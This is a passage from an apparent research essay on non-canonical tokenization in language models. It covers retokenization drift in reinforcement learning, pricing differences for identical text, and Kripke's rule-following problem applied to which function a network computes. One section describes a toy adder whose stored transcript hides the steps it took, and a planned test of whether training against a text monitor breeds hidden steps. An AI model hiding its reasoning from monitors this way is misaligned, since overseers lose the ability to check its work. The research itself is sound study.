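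The result in the last row is a favorable estimate, because the search picks a different split for each token based on how the model behaves. The tests also involve spelling and length, which are easier when the pieces are visible. But the search used different prompts from the final tests. When Tang and colleagues counted only failures to repeat a string as glitches, the search still repaired an average of 82% of the tokens across ten models. Average accuracy across five models also rose from 43.7% to 69.3% on questions about things whose names contain glitch tokens.

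This is strong evidence against strict repair into canonical tokens, at least for these strings. It's also a difficulty for the canonical view, under which the fort-building game is the model's answer about "fortawesome" and the better answer is a response to irregular input. But the network might be repairing the pieces into familiar words, such as "fort" and "awesome", instead of working from the letters. Splits also aren't generally better. When Tang and colleagues deleted the merges behind all glitch tokens, 6.5% of Qwen's normal tokens and 9.7% of Llama's began to fail.

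An experiment with invented names could separate these remaining possibilities. A passage would introduce two names that differ by one letter, such as "Velmora" and "Velmara", and give a different fact about each. Questions about these facts would use random segmentations of the names, and a matching set would use pairs of familiar names of similar length. A network that works from the text should keep the invented names apart about as well as the familiar ones. A network that repairs input into known words has no entry for either invented name, so it should confuse them much more often when the segmentation changes. Such a network might still recover canonical pieces of the names, so the experiment should also remove those pieces from the hidden states and compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing random vectors of the same length.

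## Models that write non-canonical sequences themselves

The encoder never produces [a, b], but the toy model writes it in one run out of ten. Each token a model writes becomes context for the next, so the network then processes a non-canonical sequence that nobody constructed on purpose. If a user then asks the yes-or-no question about the text, the model answers yes with probability 0.6. If the software had stored the reply as text and encoded it again, the network would have received [ab], and the probability would have been 0.9.

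When the software keeps the original tokens, the model answers yes about its own "ab" 85.7% of the time. This is the summation view's weighted answer, so ordinary use does produce it when the model wrote the text.

### How often it happens

Chatzi and colleagues took 100 short Wikipedia texts per language and had models translate, spell-check or rephrase them. They ran each prompt 100 times and changed only the random seed. The table gives the percentage of outputs that were non-canonical, with Llama 3.1 8B first and Qwen2.5 7B second:

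| Output language | Translation | Spell checking | Rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 5.5 / 8.6 | 0.2 / 0.7 |
| French | 3.5 / 8.6 | 11.8 / 18.4 | 2.2 / 3.7 |
| Portuguese | 3.9 / 10.0 | 11.9 / 16.8 | 2.2 / 3.0 |
| German | 6.1 / 17.6 | 10.4 / 19.0 | 5.7 / 4.9 |
| Swahili | 18.6 / 37.2 | 17.4 / 19.4 | 10.3 / 18.0 |
| Turkish | 27.6 / 44.4 | 26.8 / 33.4 | 17.0 / 17.0 |

The source texts had at most 300 characters, so these rates are high for such short outputs. Spell checking may raise the English rate. The researchers had replaced about one in ten lowercase letters, which breaks words into small tokens, and the model perhaps copies some of these tokens into the corrected words. All six languages use the Latin alphabet. In most other scripts, a token often covers no more than one character, which leaves few alternative segmentations.

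Geh and colleagues found that the share of canonical outputs falls as models write longer texts. We would expect this because one non-canonical pair makes the whole sequence non-canonical. If each token independently has a chance ε of breaking canonicality, n tokens stay canonical with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With ε = 0.001, 39% of 500-token outputs would be non-canonical.

The rates can be very low in English mathematics. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, decoded and re-encoded outputs from four models on addition and school mathematics. Up to 5.2% of outputs changed for the smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, and at most 0.39% for the other three. Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.24% on the school problems, whereas Chatzi and colleagues measured 4.2% for the same model on similar English problems. The sampling method may explain much of this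 difference, because Dong and Qin sampled only from the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability, which removes many unlikely non-canonical continuations.

In August 2026, a reader commented on *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression*, a research agenda posted on the forum LessWrong, with informal measurements of non-canonical output in several models. The commenter found rates between 0 and 5% of tokens, depending on the context, and almost none for English prompts. But when the commenter asked for "key" immediately followed by "board", several models wrote [key, board], although the encoder has a single token for "keyboard".

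The commenter also found that larger models write non-canonical tokens less often, but one of the people behind the agenda replied that they had seen no such decline. The commenter counted tokens, while the people behind the agenda counted whole outputs. Suppose a small model breaks canonicality at 0.2% of tokens and writes 200 of them, while a large one does so at 0.1% and writes 500. Then 33% of the small model's outputs are non-canonical, compared with 39% of the large model's. Dong and Qin's results support the commenter even when counted by output. They found 12 changed outputs among 6,144 from Qwen3 1.7B and one among 6,144 from Qwen3 8B, though two models are weak evidence of a trend.

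### Different prices for the same text

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, so segmentation can affect the bill. In one of Chatzi and colleagues' examples, Qwen2.5 7B translated a sentence about a Brazilian river into German twice. The translations were identical, but one had 26 tokens and the other 28, because the model divided "südöstlichen" and "Brasilien" differently. At a fixed price per token, the 28-token version costs 7.7% more.

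They looked for such pairs in the two open models and in five proprietary ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all released in 2024 or 2025. In German, every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite produced some identical texts with different token counts. Where the counts differed, the version with the most tokens cost up to 15% more than the one with the fewest. For GPT-5 mini, at least 7% of the Turkish and Swahili prompts produced at least one such pair.

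A prompt counts toward the 7% if any two of its 100 runs have the same text but different numbers of tokens. Because 100 runs contain 4,950 pairs, the 7% isn't the chance that two particular customers pay different prices. But the method misses some differences in segmentation. Several of the companies disclose only the number of tokens, so two segmentations of equal length look the same.

The differences can add up in longer texts. When GPT-4o mini translated longer articles into German and wrote a word in non-canonical form, it used the same form for all later occurrences in 88% of cases. It switched to the canonical form for all of them in 10% and mixed the two in 2%. If the non-canonical form has one extra token and the model uses it ten times, the customer pays for ten extra tokens.

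This looks like copying, which would mean that the network responds to both the word and how it segmented the word earlier. But if a word's non-canonical form is very probable in every context, that form would also repeat without copying. A direct test would replace the first occurrence with its canonical form and let the model continue. Cao and Rimell's results make copying likely, since a repeated word had a far lower loss in their models when it had appeared earlier in the same segmentation.

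### An adder whose transcript leaves out steps

The LessWrong commenter also built a very small network that adds numbers, to show that a stored text can misstate how a model reached its answer. The network has two layers and uses vectors of 16 numbers. It writes numbers backwards and pads them with zeros, so 57 + 68 = 125 becomes "750 + 860 = 521".

The network writes the answer one digit at a time. It adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1. Then it adds 5, 6 and the carried 1 to get 12, writes 2 and carries 1. Finally, it writes the carried 1. Each run of the network produces one digit and can use the digits already written.

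The tokenizer, however, has single tokens for three-digit numbers. When the software stores the text and encodes it again, [5, 2, 1] becomes [521], and the sequence shrinks from 13 tokens to 7. Anyone who analyses the re-encoded version would conclude that the network produced the sum in a single run, which it can't do at this size. When the commenter trained it on both formats, it learned to add with single-digit tokens but not with three-digit tokens. Networks with vectors of about 64 numbers began to succeed with three-digit tokens.

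The commenter chose the size and trained the behavior directly, so the example only proves that such a mismatch is possible. Current models don't seem to write numbers in non-canonical form. The commenter next planned to test whether reinforcement learning alone would produce hidden steps if a monitor penalised something in the canonically encoded text.

The adder is a clear case where re-encoding loses information that matters for choosing between the views. The string "521" is the same under either tokenization. A function over strings can describe the network's answer, but the number of runs the network needed depends on the token sequence.

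### Re-encoding in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the tokens of good answers more probable and those of bad answers less probable. If the trainer receives only the text of an answer, it has to encode that text again and may adjust the probabilities of tokens the model never wrote, such as [hav, ing] when the model wrote [h, aving].

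The toy model shows what this does to training. Let the string "ab" earn a reward of 1 and every other string 0. The expected reward is p([ab]) + p([a, b]) = 0.70, and training should follow its gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights raises it fastest:

$$\nabla p([ab]) + \nabla p([a, b]).$$

The trainer estimates this by averaging ∇ log p(t) over the rewarded samples t, with unrewarded samples counting as zero. Since ∇ log p(t) = ∇p(t)/p(t), and each sequence turns up with probability p(t), the average comes out as exactly the sum above. If the trainer re-encodes the text, every rewarded sample becomes [ab], and the average is instead

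$$0.70\, \nabla \log p([ab]) = \frac{0.70}{0.60}\, \nabla p([ab]) \approx 1.17\, \nabla p([ab]).$$

Training on the sampled tokens raises the marginal probability of "ab", the quantity in the summation view. If the model succeeds with [a, b], training on re-encoded text raises the probability of [ab] instead. If training also penalizes failures, a failed attempt written as [a, b] makes [ab] less probable.

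Engineers call this *retokenization drift*. *No More Retokenization Drift*, published in October 2025 by the Agent Lightning team and the developers of vLLM (a program for running models), lists three causes. The same word can be segmented in several ways, software reformats the model's requests to outside tools, and different programs format conversations differently. The last two usually change the text itself, so they don't bear on segmentation invariance. Reformatting a tool request changed the text in nine out of nine cases that Dong and Qin constructed.

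The standard correction in reinforcement learning, based on importance sampling, weights each token by the ratio of the trainer's probability for it to the model's probability when sampling it. This doesn't directly help here, because re-encoding gives the trainer a token that the model didn't sample. NVIDIA's *On-Policy Corrections*, documentation for its training software, puts re-tokenization first among three causes of mismatches between these probabilities.

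### How much the mismatch matters

Dong and Qin measured the effect on a single training update. They computed an update for Qwen2.5 0.5B from eight sampled answers to three-digit addition problems, then computed it again after splitting some of the tokens in two. They divided the distance between these updates by the distance between updates from two different batches of answers. A ratio of 1 means that changing the segmentation moves the update as far as changing the data:

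| Tokens split | Ratio |
|---|---|
| 3%, chosen at random | 0.475 |
| One per answer, the last possible | 0.433 |
| One per answer, at random | 0.556 |
| One per answer, the first possible | 0.715 |
| About a third, at random | 0.945 |

Splitting one token per answer affects about 4% of the tokens but shifts the update roughly half as far as entirely new data would. The shifts pointed partly in the same direction from batch to batch, so they might add up over training instead of averaging out.

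Real pipelines change far fewer tokens than Dong and Qin's experiments did. In the same four models, re-encoding the outputs changed at most 0.08% of tokens, compared with 3% in their mildest experiment. It also mostly merged tokens rather than splitting them as the experiments did. Of 274 stretches that differed, re-encoding merged tokens in 201, moved a boundary in 65 and split tokens in only 8.

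They also compared pairs of complete training runs on school mathematics, splitting a tenth of the tokens in one run of each pair. The run with unsplit tokens finished ahead in 14 of 18 pairs, and the average difference was 1.6 percentage points in its favor (95% interval −1.2 to 3.8). Their preregistered analysis excluded two pairs and found a clearer difference of 2.9 points, but the run with split tokens had finished ahead in both excluded pairs. Runs that differed only in the order of the data varied by about 10 points, so 18 pairs are too few to establish a difference this small.

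For English mathematics, then, re-encoding unchanged text is probably a minor problem. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) describes sudden jumps in the training loss of agents that call tools, but doesn't separate the effect of segmentation from that of changes to the text. The problem could be much more common in Turkish or Swahili, where a fifth to two fifths of short translations were non-canonical, but nobody seems to have measured its effect on training in those languages.

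One might hope to repair the update by weighting tokens differently. Dong and Qin prove that this fails in a simple model with a separate table of probabilities for each tokenization. Take the four strings "aa", "ab", "ba" and "bb", and suppose training rewards "ab". If each string is one token, the update lowers the scores of the other strings in proportion to their probabilities. With a step of size λ, the ratio between "ba" and "bb" changes by

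$$\Delta \log \frac{p(ba)}{p(bb)} = \lambda\,\bigl(p(bb) - p(ba)\bigr).$$

If "ba" has probability 0.3 and "bb" 0.1, a step with λ = 1 reduces their ratio from 3 to about 2.46. If each letter is a token, the update doesn't change the probabilities after a first letter "b", so the ratio stays at 3. This holds for any choice of weights, so the two tokenizations agree only if the update is zero. The proof doesn't cover real networks, which share their weights between tokenizations, but all five training objectives that Dong and Qin tried on real networks left a substantial difference.

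### Keeping the tokens

Several teams have dealt with drift by passing token IDs through the whole system instead of text. Hugging Face gives the rule as "never re-encode tokens you've decoded". Since version 0.10.2, vLLM can return the token IDs of the prompt and the reply along with the text. *ProRL Agent* (2026), a system for training agents over many turns, keeps the original IDs of the model's output and encodes only new messages, such as tool results. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) describes Miles, a training system that does the same by keeping a list of tokens it can extend but never rewrite.

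This fixes the training problem by making non-canonical input routine. If the model writes [he, llo], that sequence stays in the conversation and the network reads it again at every later turn. The software that checks LMSYS's token lists compares the decoded text between message boundaries, so it treats two segmentations of the same message as equal, even though the network may respond to them differently.

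The rule requires control over what the network reads. When separate agent software builds each prompt from text, putting the old tokens back can produce a sequence that differs from what the network read. *Agent Lightning v1.0* therefore joins two consecutive calls into one training example only if their tokens match exactly, and otherwise starts a new example. In its coding experiments, only 36% of task attempts formed a single example, though some splits occurred because agents summarised their history or started subagents. The extra examples add computing time because the trainer processes the shared beginning of the conversation again for each one.

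### Generation leaves the canonical set

The canonical view defines f(s) as F(enc(s)) and treats all other inputs as irrelevant. But a model given a canonical prompt can produce a non-canonical sequence. The toy model goes from [a], which is canonical, to [a, b], which isn't, and a softmax gives every such step a positive probability. Chatzi and colleagues proved that, for the common tokenizers, no further tokens make the sequence canonical again, so the rest of the reply depends on F's values at inputs the canonical view treats as irrelevant.

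Models rarely write non-canonical sequences in English, so for many purposes these sequences can be ignored. To rule them out entirely, the software has to do something it normally doesn't, such as forbidding non-canonical steps while the model writes. This changes the text the model produces. In the toy model, masking those steps raised the probability of "a" from 0.05 to 0.15.

The software can instead re-encode the text after every token. When the toy model writes [a, b], the software replaces this with [ab] before the network runs again. The model still writes "ab" 70% of the time, and it now answers yes with probability 0.9 whichever way it wrote the text. This would take some extra computation, because software normally stores the network's intermediate results for earlier tokens and would have to recompute them from the first changed token onwards.

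Re-encoding at every step would also make the probability of a string easy to compute, because the next token's probability would no longer depend on how the model had divided the text so far. Let Q(j) be the probability that the model's text at some point consists of exactly the first j characters of s, with Q(0) = 1. Then

$$Q(j) = \sum_i Q(i)\; p\bigl(s_{i+1 \dots j} \mid \mathrm{enc}(s_{1 \dots i})\bigr),$$

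where i runs over the positions from which a single token reaches j. Multiplying the last Q by the probability of stopping gives the probability of the whole string. For "ab", this is 0.60 + 0.15 × 2/3 = 0.70, and the model always stops there. In general the result differs from both the canonical probability and the marginal probability of the original model, because the network reads different contexts along the way. It is a function over strings that uses F only at canonical inputs, but it belongs to a system that re-encodes constantly, while the training systems of 2025 and 2026 increasingly avoid re-encoding altogether.

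## Whether the complete table of outputs settles which function is computed

The same network can be part of systems that compute different functions over strings. We could try to identify which of these is the model's own function by recording the network's output for every possible input. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that no record of a person's answers could settle a question of this kind, and he extended the argument to machines.

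### Plus and quus

Suppose you have only ever added numbers below 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic says that this is a mistake, because by "plus" you have always meant another function, which Kripke calls *quus*:

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

All your past answers fit quus as well as plus, and if you meant quus, you should now answer 5. Kripke agrees that the suggestion is wild, but asks what fact about you makes it false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) points out that the sceptic allows you perfect memory and full access to the facts about your mind and behaviour. Most readers therefore take the question to be whether any such fact exists, rather than how you could know it.

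You might reply that you learned a general method, such as counting out two heaps of marbles, combining them and counting the result. The sceptic then says that by "count" you meant "quount", which has given the same result as counting in every case so far. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that this starts a regress, because the sceptic can reinterpret any further rule you cite in the same way.

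A more promising reply is that you meant plus because you are disposed to answer 125, meaning you would give that answer if someone asked. But your dispositions are finite too. Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, calls a number inaccessible if it is too long for you to take in before you die. You have no disposition to add inaccessible numbers, so your dispositions fit both addition and any function that differs from it only on those numbers.

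People also have dispositions to make mistakes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smith answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19 because she always forgets to carry. Her dispositions fit the description that she means addition and gets it wrong, but they also fit the description that she means a different function, addition without carrying, for which 28 is the right answer. We want to say that she means addition, but if her dispositions determine what she means, then she means the other function.

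Kripke's most general objection is that dispositions concern what someone *will* answer, while meaning concerns what they *should* answer. Boghossian doubts that meaning is normative in this strict sense and thinks the argument from error is more important.

### Kripke's remarks on machines

It might seem clearer which function a machine computes than which function a person computes, because a machine embodies a definite procedure. Kripke discussed this briefly in the book and at length in a 1984 lecture. Burgess summarises the lecture from a transcript in *Kripke on Functionalism* (2016).

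Real machines have limited memory, so Kripke compares them to *finite automata*, abstract machines with a fixed number of internal states. These can add numbers of any length but can't multiply them. To add digit by digit from the right, an automaton only has to store the carry, while multiplying longer numbers takes more memory. We could instead describe a calculator by an ideal program with unlimited memory, but then the physical device only approximates the program, since its parts eventually fail. Its outputs fit both multiplication and "nultiplication", which gives the product for inputs below some enormous number N and zero otherwise.

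Kripke argues that a machine malfunctions only relative to a program, a point Burgess considers the most crucial in the discussion. We therefore can't establish that the calculator computes multiplication by saying that it would multiply correctly if it didn't malfunction. If it outputs zero for an enormous product, it is faulty as a multiplier but works perfectly as a nultiplier. *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (Buechner 2011) describes the resulting circle, in which we need to know which function a machine computes to idealise its behaviour, and need to idealise its behaviour to know which function it computes. The designers' intentions break the circle for ordinary machines, but they couldn't for an object that, in Kripke's phrase, "just fell from the sky".

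Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, replies that we can avoid the circle without appealing to anything so special. He argues that the usual definition of physical computation needs only a very minor elaboration to answer Kripke. But Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View*, argues that the problem threatens even the ordinary definition of a computer as a machine that performs physical computations.

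Stabler describes the problem as one about functions with infinite domains, such as addition. A language model's network computes a function from token sequences to outputs. That function has a finite domain, so the problem may not apply to it, whoever is right about addition.

### A table with no missing rows

If a network has V tokens in its vocabulary and reads at most n of them at a time, the number of possible inputs is

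$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} V^k.$$

GPT-2 has V = 50,257 and n = 1,024, which gives about $10^{4814}$ token sequences. Nobody could write out the whole table, but the weights determine every row, and we can calculate any row by running the network.

A complete table of outputs rules out rivals like quus, which agrees with plus on the cases so far but differs elsewhere. Two functions that agree on every row of a complete table are the same function, so a rival to the network's function F would have to differ from F for at least one token sequence. Running the network on that sequence would refute the rival.

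A reader of Feser's blog post *Kripke contra computationalism* (2012) gave the example of a computer that takes the inputs 0101 and 1010 and returns 1111. It might be adding 5 and 10 in binary, or writing a 1 wherever either input has one. Given 0101 twice, an adder returns 1010 and the other machine returns 0101, so a full table would distinguish the two.

Kripke remarked that people can't encode each case of addition separately in the brain. The network doesn't store the rows of its output table separately either, but it has an output for every input within its limits, so none of those inputs corresponds to Boghossian's inaccessible numbers.

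The complete table of outputs describes the network as a mathematical object, but the chip that runs the network can still fail. Kripke held that such a failure is relative to a program, though engineers can check the chip against the stored weights. The table also has no rows for inputs longer than n tokens, so it can't establish that a model that adds correctly within that length computes addition for all numbers.

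The length limit matters even for a text whose canonical sequence fits. The canonical sequence for 3,000 characters of English usually fits into GPT-2's 1,024 tokens, but the sequence that makes each character its own token doesn't. The sum over segmentations then lacks some terms, though these would probably be tiny.

### Different functions from the same table

None of these limits affects the toy model, whose inputs are all short. Its answer to the yes-or-no question has probability 0.9 after [ab] and 0.6 after [a, b]. The table also contains the probabilities with which the model writes each sequence. From these numbers we can get several answers for the string "ab":

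| Rule | Probability of yes for "ab" |
|---|---|
| Use the canonical segmentation | 0.9 |
| Weight each segmentation by its share of the string's probability | 0.857 |
| Use single characters | 0.6 |
| Require every segmentation to agree | none |

The single-character rule's 0.6 comes from the table in the same way as the 0.9, though few people would propose that rule for this model. The reason to prefer 0.9 is that the standard encoder produces [ab], and the encoder isn't in the table. Approximate agreement doesn't determine a single value either. If f("ab") may differ from each output by up to 0.2, every value from 0.7 to 0.8 qualifies.

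The row for [a, b] looks like any other row, so we can't tell from the table whether [a, b] belongs to the function's intended domain. We also can't tell that it spells the same string as [ab] without using the decoder. Even if we know that it does, nothing in the table marks 0.6 as an error.

A complete table of Smith's answers would still contain 28 for 19 + 19, and we could still describe the table as addition with mistakes or as flawless addition without carrying. Completing the table therefore answers Kripke's argument from finitude, which relies on missing cases, but not his argument from error, which applies to the cases we already have.

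The table and the decoder together settle whether the network is segmentation-invariant. If it is, the canonical rule and the weighted sum give the same answer for any text the model reads, and we don't have to choose between them. The networks that researchers have tested are at best approximately invariant, so for them we need another way to choose.

Zheng and colleagues gave OLMo 2 7B easy science questions, and it did far worse when they were tokenized into single characters. If the model answers a question correctly in canonical form but wrongly in single characters, it may have made an error, or the researchers may have given it an input outside its domain. The training objective, the way people use the system, or the mechanism inside the network might determine which description is right.

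### The training objective

The training objective seems to clearly settle which inputs are in the function's domain. Ordinary pretraining has almost no loss terms for non-canonical prefixes, so the model did not fail at anything it was trained to do. On this proposal, the question tokenized into single characters is outside the domain.

But the loss doesn't have a term for every canonical question either, because it is a sum over the training texts, and most questions people ask don't appear there word for word. To count a new canonical question as inside the function's domain, we have to decide whether the training texts are examples of canonical token sequences or of English text in any segmentation. Every ordinary training text fits both descriptions, just as your past sums fit both plus and quus.

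Feser reports that Buechner makes a similar point about evolution. For any program that natural selection might have given us, there is another with equal survival value, so selection can't determine which of the two we run. Likewise, two networks that differ only on non-canonical prefixes have equal losses.

A defender of this proposal can reply that developers, unlike natural selection, follow a written procedure in which they collect text and run the encoder on it. That procedure could produce the new question in its canonical tokenization but not in single characters. This is a good reason to prefer the narrower description, though it depends on how the developers prepare their data as well as on the loss.

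Whether the wrong answer counts as an error therefore depends on the training procedure. It would be an error if the developers had trained OLMo on random segmentations, including single characters. Reinforcement learning can also extend the domain to some non-canonical sequences, mostly ones that the model itself tends to write. When a model writes [h, aving] and continues from there, a trainer that keeps the original tokens rewards or penalises what follows, so the objective covers that sequence.

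### The use people make of the system

People use chatbots to get answers about text, and they don't see the segmentation. Judged by that use, OLMo's answer is an error, because the question is the same however it is segmented, and the answer is wrong. However, ordinary users never send a question as single-character tokens, because their text goes through the standard encoder, which only the researchers bypassed.

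Kripke's response to the sceptic, which he offers on Wittgenstein's behalf, also relies on use. We can properly say that Jones means addition if Jones gives the same answers as we do often enough, especially on simple sums, and the wrong answers aren't too bizarre. We can apply a similar standard to a model. OLMo agrees with us on most easy science questions in canonical form, so we can say that it answers science questions and call the exceptions mistakes. When the questions are split into single characters, it scores only about 11 points above guessing, and it seems more natural to say that it can't read the input. Qwen2.5 7B still answered most of the questions correctly when they were split that way, so its wrong answers there look like ordinary mistakes.

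It seems reasonable for the verdict to depend on how well a particular model reads such input, though this standard has no sharp threshold and people use the same network for different purposes. Buechner asks which user gets to stipulate what a computer computes, and what that user has to know, but doesn't answer. Engineers who keep a model's own tokens in the conversation need it to read [h, aving] correctly, so a bad answer after that sequence is an error in their system, while engineers who re-encode every message don't need this. And if a model's developers never thought about single-character input, they had no intention about it.

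The philosopher Brian Leftow suggested that the physical environment might fix the content of a thought when the brain alone doesn't. Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, replies that a brain and its environment together are just a larger physical system. We can still ask whether this system's next output belongs to addition or is a malfunction in a system that computes quus. Asking a programmer what a machine is for doesn't satisfy Kripke's sceptic either, because the sceptic will ask what the programmer meant.

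This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to explain in purely physical terms how people mean anything. It matters less for language models, because if we grant that people can mean addition by "plus", we can use their intentions to decide what a machine is for, provided they have intentions about the case in question.

### The mechanism inside

Experiments on word recovery suggest that networks often assemble characters into words before they answer. We could check whether OLMo did this when it produced its wrong answer. If it never assembled "gas" from its letters, the problem arose while it was processing the question. If it did, the problem may have arisen later, in steps that it also uses for canonical input. Knowing which happened would help an engineer improve the model.

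The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton. If so, we couldn't learn what a machine computes by looking inside it. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argues that Putnam's argument fails and develops an account on which a system must meet strong constraints to implement a computation. On such an account, the mechanism rules out many candidates for what a system computes. For example, a network that assembles words isn't looking up whole token sequences in a stored list.

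The mechanism doesn't rule out all of the alternatives. Peter Dillard, a critic of arguments like Feser's, pointed out that different logic gates, such as AND and OR gates, are physically different circuits. Feser answers that a circuit might be a working AND gate or a faulty gate of another kind, and that the designer's intention decides which.

The same goes for [advance, d], after which Llama 2 predicted "raft". This prediction is an error if the network is supposed to recover the word "advanced", but not if it is supposed to continue a sequence of tokens, in which "d" may begin a new word. Likewise, the mechanism that turns "farme" into "farmer" succeeds if the task is to find the intended word and fails if the task is to proofread.

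David Lewis proposed that when two candidate functions fit the facts equally well, the more *natural* one is the better interpretation. Adding treats all numbers the same way, while quadding treats large numbers differently from small ones. By this reasoning, "answer the question in the text" is more natural than "answer the question if the tokens are canonical, and otherwise do something else", so OLMo's wrong answer would be an error.

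The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several objections to Lewis, including Boghossian's doubt that one notion of naturalness could cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. A further problem, specific to tokens, is that naturalness gives us little reason to reject the rule "answer the question in a canonical sequence", because that rule only has a smaller domain and doesn't switch between two behaviours.

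### The deflationary reply

Perhaps the complete table leaves nothing to settle, because each of the functions over strings is well defined and different systems compute them. The network computes F, whose inputs are token sequences. The standard encoder followed by the network computes a function on text that gives 0.9 for "ab". A system that first picks [ab] with probability 6/7 and [a, b] with probability 1/7 outputs yes with probability 0.857. The question "which function does the model compute?" has different answers because "the model" can refer to any of these systems.

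Quus was troubling because either plus or quus could have been the function a person was using, and the two agreed on every case so far. The functions here already differ on "ab", so we can't confuse them once we know which system we have. We can then calculate the result for every string within the length limit from the weights, the encoder, the decoder and any rule for combining outputs, without knowing anyone's intentions.

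The reply also applies to OLMo's wrong answer. The system gives the right answer with the standard encoder and the wrong one with a single-character encoder. Saying that the network did or did not "really" make an error in the second case would not change these results or those of any further experiment.

Kripke's view of malfunction is compatible with this. Burgess suggests that "malfunctioning as an implementation of program T" arguably expresses a physical property once we name T. The canonical view and the summation view also no longer conflict, since the canonical view describes a system that encodes its input, while the summation view describes the texts a model produces when we sample from it.

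The deflationary reply seems right about which function each system computes. It also provides the simplest way to report an experiment, because a description such as "OLMo with single-character input" makes clear what the researchers ran.

### Errors in a named system

Naming the system specifies the function f that its outputs define, but not what makes an output an error. Any system computes its own f perfectly. When OLMo answers a canonically tokenized science question wrongly, f(s) = F(enc(s)) still holds exactly. To call the answer wrong, we have to compare f with a second function g, which gives the correct answer to each question.

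A defender of the deflationary reply can also name a target function g. The model then makes an error on any string s for which f(s) differs from g(s), and whether they differ is again a definite fact. This works well for tests with an answer key. When Llama 3.1 8B added and subtracted ten-digit numbers, g was ordinary arithmetic. Judged against g, the model made more errors with its canonical digit groups than with groups counted from the right, though it made errors with both.

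But we can compare any device with any target. If a thermometer shows 20 when someone holds it up to the sum "10 + 15", its reading differs from the correct sum, but nobody would say that it added wrongly. We would say so of a calculator that showed 20, because a calculator is for adding. If we can choose any g, we can count the differences between f and g, but we can't explain why some are failures and others only show that the device has a different task. We wanted to know which of the two a bad answer on a non-canonical prompt is.

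The distinction matters when developers have to fix something. Suppose an assistant built on the toy model writes [a, b] and the software keeps those tokens. The probability of yes is 0.6, and the developers want 0.9. They could retrain the network to give 0.9 after [a, b], or change the software to send [ab]. The fault is in the network if they had required it to handle every segmentation, but in the software if they had specified that the network would receive only canonical input. The table of outputs is the same in both cases, so the developers can't tell from it which part failed.
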